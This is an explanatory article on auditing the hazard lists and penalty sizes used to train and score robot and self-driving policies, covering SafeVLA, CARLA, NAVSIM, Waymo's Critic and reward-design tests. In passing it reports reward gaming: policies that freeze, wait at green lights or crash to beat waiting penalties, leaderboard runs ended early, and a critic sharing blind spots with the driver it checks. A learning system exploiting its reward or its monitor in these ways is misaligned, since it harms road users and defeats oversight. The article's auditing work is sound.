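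The simulator models liquids only in a limited way. According to Ai2's *Object State Changes*, a container can hold coffee, wine or water, and the simulator records whether it is full. If the container tips far enough, the liquid disappears without leaving a puddle, so the hazard of a wet floor cannot arise. Someone's coffee can be tipped out, but this is not penalised because none of the five conditions checks for it.

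The simulator represents heat just as coarsely. Ai2's *Material Properties*, which documents an older version, gives each object one of three temperatures: hot, cold or room temperature. Those three values could not represent the wax experiment described earlier, where failure began at 72°C.

### What the 83.58% fall in cost measures

Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduced the cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains the model only for task success. The table shows the figures behind this percentage. It adds the robot and object costs for each task and includes FLaRe-RS, a variant of FLaRe that subtracts the cost from the reward.

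| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe-RS | SafeVLA | Fall from FLaRe to SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.356 | 4.755 | 1.854 | 85.0% |
| Pick up an object | 7.076 | 7.496 | 0.372 | 94.7% |
| Find and pick up | 43.364 | 18.190 | 8.084 | 81.4% |
| Sum | 62.796 | 30.441 | 10.310 | 83.58% |

The percentage refers to the summed cost, and the find-and-pick-up task accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total. FLaRe's training ignored these costs. The reduction is 66% compared with FLaRe-RS, whose training took them into account.

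The size of the fall also depends heavily on the cost limit set for training. For each task, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost FLaRe had incurred, so the target was a fall of about 80%. When they changed the limit for the object-finding task to 50%, the cost fell by 52%, and with a limit of 10% it fell by 91%. This is good evidence that the method can meet a given limit, with little or no loss in task success at the 20% setting.

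Here too the paper and the code differ slightly. For the object-finding task, 20% of 12.356 is 2.471, but the example training command in PKU-Alignment's *SafeVLA* (2025), the research group's code release, sets the limit at 2.31964. The early paper also gives two sets of costs for the same trained model in different tables, and with the higher set the overall fall would be 80.8%. Neither difference changes the conclusion, but an auditor needs to know which values produced the result to reproduce it.

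The test houses were new to the robot, so it didn't reduce its penalties just by memorising particular rooms. The improvement also held when the lighting, colours and surface materials changed. With all three changed at once, the robot's penalty when searching for an object rose from 1.854 to 3.212, still about a quarter of FLaRe's in the unchanged houses. These tests varied how the listed hazards looked but added no new kinds of hazard.

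Zhang and colleagues used the same list to train the policy and to score it. If the robot had learned to avoid coolers by driving through spilled coffee, which was not on the list, its score would still have improved. The figure therefore measures only how well the robot avoids the listed events in simulation. They did not test the trained model on a real robot.

The total cost can also fall while one kind of harm gets worse. In the find-and-pick-up task, the total was 58% lower with FLaRe-RS than with FLaRe, but the part that counts disturbed objects rose slightly, from 1.957 to 2.03. An auditor should ask for the count for each trigger rather than accept the total.

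Cost can also fall because the robot gives up. Nguyen and colleagues ran the safety-trained model on 172 find-and-pick-up tasks in a modified version of the simulator. One method of choosing safer actions reduced the average cost by 65%, from 4.052 to 1.436, but task success dropped from 57% to 40%, and the share of tasks completed without any penalty stayed at 28.5%. This doesn't explain the fall that Zhang and colleagues reported, because their success rate rose slightly, but an auditor should still ask for the share of tasks completed without a penalty alongside any cumulative cost.

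### The CARLA leaderboard's infractions

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard that scores driving systems on set routes. The leaderboard's documentation lists the penalised events as infractions. A car loses points for hitting a pedestrian, another vehicle or a fixed object, for running a red light and for ignoring a stop sign. Version 2.0 added penalties for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, driving too slowly compared with nearby traffic and taking too long to get through a staged traffic situation.

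Some consequences are not included in the list of infractions. If the car drives off the road, that part of the route doesn't count towards the distance completed. The run ends early if the car strays too far from the route, stays blocked for too long or runs out of time.

The exact conditions are in ScenarioRunner, the program that stages the traffic situations and checks the car's behaviour. Its collision test ignores impacts while the car is moving at less than 0.1 metres per second, on the assumption that a stationary car isn't at fault. This is sensible when another driver runs into a car waiting at a light, but it also means that a car can stop for no reason in a fast lane, get hit from behind and receive no collision penalty. Near misses aren't penalised either, so a car can pass a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare without committing an infraction.

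CARLA can simulate adults, children, cyclists, cars, lorries, rain, fog and darkness, but its standard catalogue has no animals. According to its documentation, changing the weather affects the camera images but not the physics. A car can therefore brake as well in heavy rain as on a dry day, unless an engineer separately lowers the road's friction. Simply listing "heavy rain" would be misleading, so the third step of the inventory covers physics as well as scenery.

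The leaderboard scores finished systems, but developers who train in CARLA often write their own reward and cost. When they do, an auditor has to read both the developer's list of penalised hazards, which determines what a critic could learn, and the leaderboard's list, which determines which mistakes would show up in the published score.

### The NAVSIM score

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) built *NAVSIM* to score driving plans on recordings of real streets. A planner receives the sensor data for one moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds. The program then moves the car along that path while the other road users follow the recording. The original score is:

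score = NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 5 · EP + 2 · C) ÷ 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit something by continuing at the same speed and in the same direction. Otherwise it is 1.
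- EP (ego progress) measures how far the car gets, compared with a reference planner, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and related measures stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

Only NC, DAC and TTC deal directly with danger. The original score has no term for traffic lights, so a car could run a red light at an empty junction and still score 1.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced a second version of NAVSIM in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. It adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and a further aspect of comfort. It also cancels a penalty when the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. This prevents false alarms, such as a penalty for leaving the lane to get around a parked lorry. But if the human driver ran a red light by mistake, the planner can run it too without losing points. An inventory of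 NAVSIM therefore has to include the version and this exception as well as the names of the sub-scores.

### How the score's categories become the critic's

*Hydra-MDP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a driving planner that learns to predict NAVSIM's sub-scores. It starts with a fixed menu of up to 8,192 paths, which the researchers obtained by grouping recorded human driving. For each training scene, they ran the NAVSIM scorer on every path. A neural network learned to predict the results from the sensor data, with a separate output, or head, for each sub-score. On a new scene, the planner combines the predictions for each path and chooses the path with the best total.

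The collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision heads act as safety critics, since each predicts a kind of failure from a situation and a proposed action. They learn from a four-second simulation of each path instead of the step-by-step equations described earlier, but they have the same limitation. In a planner trained on the original score, no head has a label for running a red light. These three heads get the same training targets for a path through the empty junction whether the light is red or green.

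Another head in Hydra-MDP uses information from outside the list. It learns how closely each path matches what the human driver did. Because human drivers usually stop at red lights, this head can rank the path through the junction lower even though no rule mentions the light. Its protection depends on how often the recordings include such situations and how much weight the planner gives to imitation. An auditor can test this by turning the imitation head off and counting how many more red lights the planner runs.

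The follow-up, *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), added heads for traffic lights and lane keeping. The planner could then learn about red lights directly because somebody had written a rule that labelled them.

### The four inventories side by side

The table puts the results of the first three steps together. The fourth step, counting triggers, depends on the logs of each training run.

| Simulator or score | What triggers a penalty | What ends a run early | A hazard it cannot represent | A hazard it can represent but does not penalise |
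|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium (Goal, Button and Push tasks) | Entering a marked circle; touching a pillar, vase or gremlin; pressing the wrong button. The task decides which apply | No penalised event does | Injuring a person | Knocking over the vase in Goal1 |
| Safety-CHORES | Corners, blind spots, fragile collections, critical points, dangerous equipment | The robot's own decision to stop | Slipping on a spilled drink | Tipping out a drink |
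| CARLA leaderboard 2.0 | Collisions, red lights, stop signs, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, driving too slowly, taking too long | Leaving the route, staying blocked, running out of time | Hitting a deer | Passing a cyclist too closely |
| NAVSIM, original version | At-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, short time to collision, little progress, discomfort | Nothing; every path lasts four seconds | Another driver swerving in response to the car | Running a red light at an empty junction |

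## Finding out who chose those hazards

Once the inventory is complete, the auditor asks who put each item on the list, on what evidence, and who could have objected. The auditor can rarely tell from the code alone, because a force limit taken from injury research looks exactly like one that a programmer typed in as a placeholder. Knowing who chose the hazards can also help the auditor decide where to look for gaps, since people tend to list the dangers they know.

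An auditor usually starts with the code's version history, which shows who added each line and when, then checks comments, papers and meeting notes. These records often show that a hazard was taken from someone else's work. Bolla's 15-degree tilt limit came from an earlier benchmark, so an auditor would have to ask the people who built that benchmark why they chose 15. If nobody knows, the auditor should write "unknown" instead of supplying a plausible reason.

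### Who makes the choices

In academic work, a benchmark's creators usually write its list of hazards, and later users adopt it. When Nguyen and colleagues reused Safety-CHORES, they adopted its hazards, including the decision to count a handsaw as dangerous equipment. If the code is public, anyone can write to its authors to object, but few people outside the field know it exists.

The people who build a simulator's library of 3D models also make choices, perhaps without thinking of them as safety decisions. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) lists 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians in CARLA's library. In *X-World* (2021), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues counted only 28 pedestrians (22 adults and six children) in CARLA 0.9.10. An auditor therefore has to count the models in the version the developer used.

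A consumer-rating body can end up choosing the hazards in a simulator it didn't help make. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, designs track tests of crash avoidance for real cars. WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios* recreates these tests for a simulator, including one in which other vehicles hide a pedestrian. A developer who uses them for training adopts Euro NCAP's view of which crashes matter.

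Inside companies, safety teams usually choose the hazards, and outsiders seldom see their lists. Some companies also use a model to judge how well a car drives. In that case, an auditor needs to know who chose the model's training examples and who settled disagreements about them.

Several groups can contribute to one list of hazards. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, treat choosing test situations and choosing how to judge the car's performance in them as two related problems. In CARLA, for example, the situations come largely from government crash statistics, while the leaderboard's organisers set the penalties.

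### From police reports to a driving policy

An auditor can trace the history of the CARLA situations almost completely, starting with crash reports filled in by American police officers. In 2007, researchers at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center sorted a national sample of crashes that police had reported in 2004 into 37 types for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Each type in this pre-crash typology describes what the vehicles were doing just before the crash, such as losing control or running a red light. The typology was a tool for research on crash avoidance, and the drivers in the crashes were human.

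The organisers of the CARLA leaderboard then "selected" its situations from the NHTSA typology, according to the leaderboard's *Traffic Scenarios* page. The leaderboard's home page uses the looser phrase "based on". Neither page gives a reason for any single choice. The introduction to the list gives the number of scenarios as 10, but the list has 21 numbered entries and three variants. The 10 is probably left over from the leaderboard's first version.

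Some entries match the typology closely. The first, "Control loss without previous action", has almost the same name as one of the 37 types. Others, such as making way for an emergency vehicle or avoiding the opening door of a parked car, have no type of their own in the typology. Adding them was sensible, but the public pages don't record who did it or on what evidence.

Some hazards in the government's statistics are also missing from the simulator. The typology has two types for crashes with animals, one in which the driver was already manoeuvring and one in which the driver was not, but the leaderboard's list has none. The organisers may have left out hitting a deer because CARLA can't represent it, or because they never considered it.

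The last step is training. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used reinforcement learning to train Think2Drive (2024), a driving policy, on the scenarios of Leaderboard 2.0. They then used its drives as the data for Bench2Drive (2024), a public dataset that other driving systems learn from by imitation. The roads in that dataset have no deer, so a developer who downloads it inherits that omission without having made any decision about animals.

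Some parts of this chain are easier to correct than others. In March 2025 the leaderboard's organisers changed the penalty formula because entrants had exposed a flaw in it by ending runs early to score higher, but they left the routes and scenarios unchanged. Leaving deer out of the scenarios doesn't affect any entrant's score, so the results give the organisers no reason to add them.

### What human drivers' crashes leave out

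Crash statistics have real strengths as a source. They record harm that happened to people, and no developer of automated cars chose what went into them. Their weakness is that the count for each type depends on two things:

crashes = number of encounters × share of encounters in which a human driver fails

Suppose drivers have a million encounters a year with police officers directing traffic by hand, and crash in one of them. An automated car that misreads one officer in a thousand would misread 1,000 over the same number of encounters. A list of hazards ranked by human crashes would put this situation near the bottom, although for this car it might belong near the top.

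People and machines also fail for different reasons. Human drivers look away from the road, follow too closely and fall asleep. A computer does none of these things, but it may brake hard for a shadow, rely on an outdated map or fail to detect a lorry against a bright sky. The resulting crash may still fit one of the 37 types, because a self-driving car hit from behind is in a rear-end crash whatever made it stop. A developer who copies only the crash type will simulate a sudden stop by the car in front, but needs to test why the self-driving car itself would stop.

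Police reports omit most near misses, many minor collisions, and harm without a collision, such as a stationary car delaying an ambulance. They also group people into broad categories. The typology has types for pedestrians and cyclists but none specifically for wheelchair users. Researchers can learn little from 2004 crashes about delivery robots or rented electric scooters.

NHTSA looked beyond crash types for automated driving. It reviewed the existing typologies and proposed "behavioral competencies", things an automated car should be able to do, and then selected five example scenarios. These competencies can include following an officer's hand signals, even if no human driver has ever crashed while doing so.

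### What the standards supply

Developers often cite standards, which offer another set of categories, as the source of their hazard lists. Four standards come up repeatedly in driving and robotics.

| Standard | What it applies to | Categories it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34502 (2022) | Automated driving on limited-access highways | Disturbances to perception, disturbances from traffic, disturbances to vehicle control |
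| ASAM OpenXOntology | Shared vocabulary for driving simulation | Roads and infrastructure, traffic participants, environmental conditions |
| ISO 10218 (revised 2025) | Industrial robots and their workplaces | Mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise, vibration, radiation, material and ergonomic hazards |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, such as mobile servants and robots that carry people | Among others: charging, robot shape, motion, wrong autonomous decisions, navigation errors, people failing to notice the robot |

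ISO 34502 makes up for one weakness of crash statistics by including some traffic situations that no police officer has recorded. It derives disturbances from traffic by combining the shape of the road, the car's own manoeuvre, and the positions and movements of the vehicles around it. But the standard covers highways, where there are few pedestrians and no pavements, and it leaves out misuse, cybersecurity and the design of the controls that people use. A developer of a city taxi who cites it as the basis for a complete hazard list is applying it beyond its scope.

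ASAM, an industry association for automotive simulation and testing, publishes OpenXOntology, an ontology of road traffic. It formally defines things such as lanes and pedestrians, and the relations between them, so that different programs use the terms in the same way. An auditor can use it to check whether a simulator contains every kind of road user the ontology defines. It doesn't mark any of them as dangerous, so it can't replace a hazard list.

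The hazard categories in the robot standards are broad. "Mechanical" covers both a pinched finger and a crushed chest, and somebody still has to turn it into a test that a simulator can run. But for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, ISO/TS 15066 set numerical limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed that specification. Researchers in Mainz supplied evidence for the pressure limits by testing when contact became painful at 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. This is far better evidence than most simulator thresholds have, but it doesn't show what a child or a frail person can tolerate, which matters if a developer borrows the limits for a home robot.

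National standards bodies nominate the experts who write these documents in ISO's working groups. Most of these experts work for manufacturers, suppliers, testing firms, research institutes or government agencies. At ASAM, the equivalent work is done by its members, mainly carmakers, suppliers, software firms and research institutes. This brings in people who know how machines fail, but it also favours organisations that can pay for staff time and travel, which a pedestrians' group or a disability charity often can't.

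A published ISO standard names the committee that prepared it but not the individuals. The committee is ISO/TC 22 for the road vehicle standard and ISO/TC 299 for the two robot standards. An auditor can ask a national body which organisations took part, and the British Standards Institution states in its editions that it will supply a list on request. The public can usually also comment on a draft through the national body, so the third question has a clear answer for ISO standards, at least for people who hear about the draft in time.

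### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo uses a model for some of the judging. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes three systems that Waymo develops together. The Driver chooses the car's path, the Simulator generates the traffic and sensor readings in which the Driver practises, and the Critic evaluates the driving. All three begin as copies of one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Engineers adapt it to each task to make a "teacher", then train a smaller "student" to imitate each teacher, because the teachers are too large to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

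The three systems work together in two loops. In the first, the Driver practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. Waymo credits the Simulator and the Critic with powering this loop, but doesn't explain how a judgement by the Critic becomes a number in the reward. The second loop starts on real roads:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in recordings of the driverless fleet.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them.
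3. The Simulator tests the result, and the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

Waymo's Critic helps determine which driving counts as bad, while the safety critics described earlier use a definition of failure they are given. The Critic therefore belongs in the auditor's column for who chose the hazard.

The December post describes the Critic's criteria only in general phrases such as "driving quality" and "suboptimal driving behavior". Waymo's later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, is a little more specific, listing safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable the braking feels.

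Neither post lists events or thresholds, gives an error rate, or explains how the Critic weighs comfort against risk. Waymo also doesn't disclose who labelled the examples the Critic learned from, or what happened when the labellers disagreed. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the first post followed several deadly incidents involving pets, though a Waymo spokesperson denied that it was a response to bad press. Neither post explains whether the Critic treats a cat as a life to protect or just as a small object on the road.

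Waymo writes in the later post that its larger models let the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. This is a reasonable argument against long lists of hand-written rules, but somebody at Waymo still tuned the Critic to catch certain behaviour and decided which recordings it would learn from. An auditor with access to the company should ask for the labelling instructions, which are probably the closest thing to a written hazard list for such a model.

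These posts also promote Waymo's approach. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour the company because of its head start. That is a reason to ask for the details Waymo left out, though not to disbelieve its description.

### One base for three systems

Building all three systems on one model has clear advantages. A large model can recognise dangers that nobody listed. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A rule about free space would let the car drive past, but a model with general knowledge of fire can suggest another route. If the Critic has the same knowledge, it can flag when the Driver goes too close. The three systems also represent a scene in the same way, so improving the base model can improve all three.

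The Simulator, Driver and Critic may all make the same mistakes. Suppose the base model has learned that people in wheelchairs always travel in the direction they face. The Simulator may then never generate someone in a wheelchair rolling backwards into the road. The Driver may not yield to such a person, and the Critic may not flag a recording in which the car fails to slow down.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the Driver makes a serious misjudgement on 1 trip in 1,000, and the Critic misses 1 misjudgement in 100. If their errors are independent, a misjudgement goes unnoticed on 1 trip in 100,000. But if half of the Driver's misjudgements come from the shared base, and the Critic misses all of those, the rate rises to 0.0005 + 0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000505, or about 1 trip in 2,000. That is about fifty times higher. The Critic's overall accuracy on ordinary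 test cases could look the same in both situations.

Waymo is aware of the general problem, and warns in the later post that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Unlike the Driver, the Critic works from recordings, so it also has data on what happened next. If the car almost hit somebody, the measured distances may show it even when the base model misinterpreted the scene.

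A validation layer in the car also tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but according to the December account, the foundation model also produces signals for validating paths. The layer may therefore get some of its information from that model, and an auditor should ask which part. Reports from riders and local residents are another check, and they come from outside the models.

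The fleet's record is evidence that the whole arrangement works well in general. Waymo reported a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over well above 100 million driverless miles. That average is little help in judging the small groups and rare situations where a shared error would be hardest to notice. A more direct test would be to collect mistakes found without the Critic, through complaints, crashes or human reviewers, and count how many the Critic had flagged. Waymo has published no such figure in either account.

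### The wheelchair user who moves backwards

The backwards wheelchair user is a real person, Adam, a friend of Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017) describes how Adam, who has cerebral palsy, pushes himself backwards with his feet and looks over his shoulder. He moves faster than most pedestrians, and his path can seem erratic. Well-meaning strangers at crossings sometimes grab his chair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement.

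Treviranus later tested models for automated vehicles with footage of a friend who travels this way. According to Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a policy brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, the system didn't recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the vehicle should drive on through the junction, which would have hit her. Treviranus then tested the developers' newer models, which had been trained on more images of wheelchair users. Those models would also have run her over, but with "greater confidence", according to 1Cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier*, an unsigned study note.

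This story is weak evidence. Moura calls it anecdotal, and the retellings leave out which models were tested and how many trials were run. The friend also changes from "he" in the 2017 article to "she" in the later ones. The test used images, whereas a car with lidar and radar can measure which way somebody is moving. The story therefore can't show how any car on the road today would behave.

The mechanism is still plausible. A wheelchair user might be 3 metres from the car's path, facing away from it and rolling backwards towards it at 1.5 metres per second. They would reach the path in 2 seconds, but a model that infers direction from posture would predict that they will be 6 metres away from it by then. If 99 of every 100 wheelchair users in the training data move forwards, more data of the same kind will only increase the model's confidence in the wrong prediction.

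Treviranus blames part of the problem on how people prepare data. Analysts often delete unusual records as noise to find the main pattern, and the deleted records may include those of people who move in unusual ways. Whoever writes the rule for deleting records is then also choosing hazards. An auditor should ask to see which records the rule removed.

A machine can also endanger somebody while standing still. In October 2019 Starship Technologies began using delivery robots at the University of Pittsburgh, and paused the service within days. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues recount that a robot waiting to cross the street blocked the kerb ramp, so a doctoral student in a wheelchair could not reach the pavement and reportedly had to wait in moving traffic. The robot touched nobody, so a penalty for contact would not have applied. A wheelchair user could probably have told the designers that the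 ramp was a bad place to wait.

### What simulators include now

X-World was an attempt to add people who use wheelchairs and white canes to CARLA, which lacked them. Zhang and colleagues made 28 models of these aids, which simulator users can attach to any existing pedestrian. They also adjusted how those pedestrians walk, choose their paths and avoid obstacles, and added cane techniques such as tapping and sweeping from side to side. They took 72,000 images from 40 hours of simulated travel. The images contain 224,951 pedestrians, about a fifth of whom used a wheelchair or a cane. They also labelled 383 images from 80 online videos to compare the simulation with the real world.

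Even after the models were added to the simulator, Zhang and colleagues found that vision models generally failed to detect canes, despite ample training data. *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023) reports that the best score for canes in a follow-up competition was 8%. A thin cane can therefore be in the simulator and still be a nearly unobservable hazard for a system that relies on camera images. Large collections of real street images offered little help at the time because people with mobility aids were "mostly absent" from them, according to Ohn-Bar, Gurari and colleagues in *AVA*, a 2023 workshop.

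X-World's designers also chose which behaviour to include. They set the movements by hand to match common ways of getting about, and Adam's is not common. Recorded movement may be more varied. *HABIT* (2025) fits recordings of real human motion to CARLA's pedestrians. In an earlier project, those pedestrians followed fixed paths, did not avoid collisions and sometimes passed through solid objects. With recorded motion, an auditor would ask whose movements the researchers recorded.

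Versions of CARLA newer than the one X-World used have a setting called use_wheelchair, which seats some of the standard pedestrians in a wheelchair. But the leaderboard's list of scenarios mentions no wheelchair, cane or other mobility aid. A policy trained on those scenarios may therefore never encounter a wheelchair user, even though the simulator can now include one. To find out, an auditor can check whether the developer's version has the setting, whether the training runs turned it on, and how often the car came near one of these pedestrians.

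Simulators for pavements are less mature than those for roads. *Simulating Diverse Urban Environments for AI-Driven Mobility and Accessibility Studies* (2024) notes that AI2-THOR and similar simulators cover homes and driving simulators cover traffic, but few simulators cover varied public spaces with realistic pedestrians. It proposes MetaUrban, which generates such spaces automatically, and presents its use for improving accessibility as future work.

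Even with better models of people, someone has to decide what those people do. Moura warns developers against using synthetic data in place of better data about disabled people, but notes that collecting more real data can expose disabled people to surveillance and discrimination. Moura recommends that disabled people, including those without professional credentials, take part in audits alongside outside technical experts, and that they should not have to prove that a system is biased.

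A small study by Asha, Smith and colleagues (2021), *Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles*, shows what earlier involvement can look like. The researchers worked out how a wheelchair user and an automated car might communicate at a crossing. One of them uses a powered wheelchair and took part in the design sessions. One person can't speak for all wheelchair users, and somebody who steers with a joystick may never think of rolling backwards as a hazard. An auditor reviewing a hazard list should therefore ask how many people the developer consulted, how they get about, and which items changed because of what they said.

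## Checking how much each hazard costs

A listed hazard can have almost no effect on training if its penalty is too small. Suppose a simulator gives a delivery robot 1 point per metre and deducts 5 for each person it knocks over. A robot that knocks over one person on a 200-metre errand scores 195, while one that stays at the depot scores 0. Once auditors know what is on the list and who put it there, they need to check the size of each penalty.

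### The indifference test

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that needs only arithmetic. It compares a trip in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it crashes halfway there, and one in which it stays parked. For each trip, the auditor adds up every reward and penalty the simulator would give from start to finish to get the return, G.

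Most people would rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. If the returns come out in a different order, the reward fails at once. If the order is right, there is a probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same on average:

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

A car that succeeds more often than p scores better by driving, and a car that succeeds less often scores better by staying parked. To compare p with accident records, the auditor converts it to a distance:

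kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and 0.5 stands for the half trip before the crash.

In an invented example, a 10 km trip has a return of +100 for success, −1,000 for a crash and 0 for staying parked.

- p = (0 + 1,000) ÷ (100 + 1,000) = 0.909
- Successful trips per crash = 0.909 ÷ 0.091 = 10
- Kilometres per collision = (10 + 0.5) × 10 = 105

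With a crash penalty ten times the size of the reward, a car that crashes once every 106 km would still score better by driving than by staying parked. To require a million kilometres per collision before driving scores better, the developer would need a crash return of about −10 million.

The 105 km distance depends on small details. It falls to 100 km if the car also earns 50 points for the first half of the trip, which makes the crash return −950. It falls to 68 km if the parked car loses 50 points for waiting, and to 10.5 km if trips are 1 km long.

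The auditor can run the same test on any listed hazard by replacing G(crash) with that hazard's return. If hitting a bollard and hitting a pedestrian both return −1,000, the test gives 105 km for both, which might be tolerable for bollards but not for pedestrians.

The test doesn't determine what distance is acceptable, so Knox and colleagues compare its result with human crash records. They also suggest pricing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to the passenger, a car would break even at 580,000 successful trips per death, or about 5.8 million km. American drivers travel much further than that per death, so pricing outcomes in money can still set too lenient a standard.

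### What the test found in earlier research

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, all from before 2022, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its learning problem, so Knox's team wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They had enough information to apply the test to nine of the ten.

In seven of the nine rewards, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked. The other two scored staying parked higher, but even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate from police-reported crashes, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 for any of the nine to require safer driving than theirs. One of the rewards was for a racing video game, and Knox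 and colleagues exempt it from road standards.

Their appendix gives the reward from *Model-free deep reinforcement learning for urban autonomous driving*, a 2019 paper by Jianyu Chen and colleagues. At a steady 5 metres per second on a straight road, the car earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second. It loses 10 points for a collision, about what it earns in 0.2 seconds. A collision also ends the run, which acts as a further penalty. The car loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second it waits, so in ten seconds of waiting it loses the same 10 points as for a collision.

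*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a car that finds an obstacle blocking its lane may learn to drive into it, because the penalties for waiting eventually add up to more than the penalty for the crash.

Designers seldom choose low penalties like these by deciding how much risk is acceptable. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. An auditor who asks why the penalty for a collision is 10 may therefore learn only that the car drove satisfactorily with that value.

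### The case for small penalties

Developers have a reason to keep penalties small. Early in training, the car drives badly and crashes often. If the penalty is heavy, it can correctly learn that it scores best by not moving, and then it never gets the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reply that developers can deal with it in other ways. They can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The penalty should rise because one that suits a beginner is too low for a competent driver. Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule.

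There is some evidence for the first remedy. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, discuss an earlier system whose reward had penalties for collisions and for leaving the road but nothing for progress. A car that never moved would have had a perfect score in traffic that reacts to it. The system learned to drive anyway, partly because it also learned by imitating human drivers. (Its training traffic replayed recordings, so a stationary car also got hit.)

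Points earned while stationary can stop a car from moving, as can a heavy collision penalty. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an older driving policy whose reward includes points for good position, orientation and speed. In one setting, the car stayed still on many routes because it still earned points for position and orientation. In another, it sometimes waited at green lights for the next red, when standing still would earn the full speed reward. If a developer says a higher collision penalty made the car freeze, the auditor should check whether the car also earns points while standing still.

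Abouelazm and colleagues changed the structure of the reward. They ranked the objectives, removed the penalty for running out of time, and added a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles and obstacles. They also made the collision penalty depend on speed:

collision penalty = 0.5 + 0.5 × (speed ÷ top speed)

In simulated junctions without traffic lights, their reward reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with other rewards. They kept the weight on progress high because they expected that the car would otherwise stay still. An audit should catch that the penalty for leaving the road is always 1, which is larger than the penalty for any collision below top speed. Judged by these two penalties alone, a car below top speed that has to choose between the verge and another vehicle is penalized less for hitting the vehicle.

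### Testing the CaRL reward

CaRL is a good driving policy for the test because Jaeger and colleagues, who trained it with their own reward, published that reward in full. At each step the car earns the percentage of the route it has just covered. Lesser faults, such as speeding, reduce that amount. Hitting something or running a red light ends the run and also subtracts 1 point. If the car doesn't move for 90 seconds, the run ends with no further penalty. The training routes in CARLA are 1 km long.

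- Success: G = 100
- Crash halfway: G = 50 − 1 = 49
- Parked: G = 0

The crash scores 49 points more than staying parked, so the reward fails the first part of the test. The formula gives p = (0 − 49) ÷ (100 − 49) = −0.96, which isn't a probability. A crash scores less than staying parked only if it happens in the first 10 metres.

The collision penalty would have to exceed 50 just to rank the three trips correctly. It would have to be 100 million to require a million kilometres per collision.

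When the car crashes, it mostly loses the reward for the rest of the route, so the loss depends on where the crash happens. A crash halfway along loses 51 points compared with finishing, and a crash with 10 metres left loses 2. After a near miss, when the car comes within about a second of a collision, the simulator halves its reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, the car covers about 228 metres in that time and loses about 11 points, which is more than it would lose by crashing 10 metres from the end. The loss from a collision doesn't depend on whether the car hits a pedestrian or a traffic cone.

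Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that early in training the car wouldn't lose points for starting to drive. A car still earns the highest possible return by finishing without a fault. The results were good by the standards of the field. On a CARLA benchmark, CaRL's pedestrian collision rate was 0.01, against 0.45 for Roach, and its vehicle collision rate was 0.36, against 2.42.

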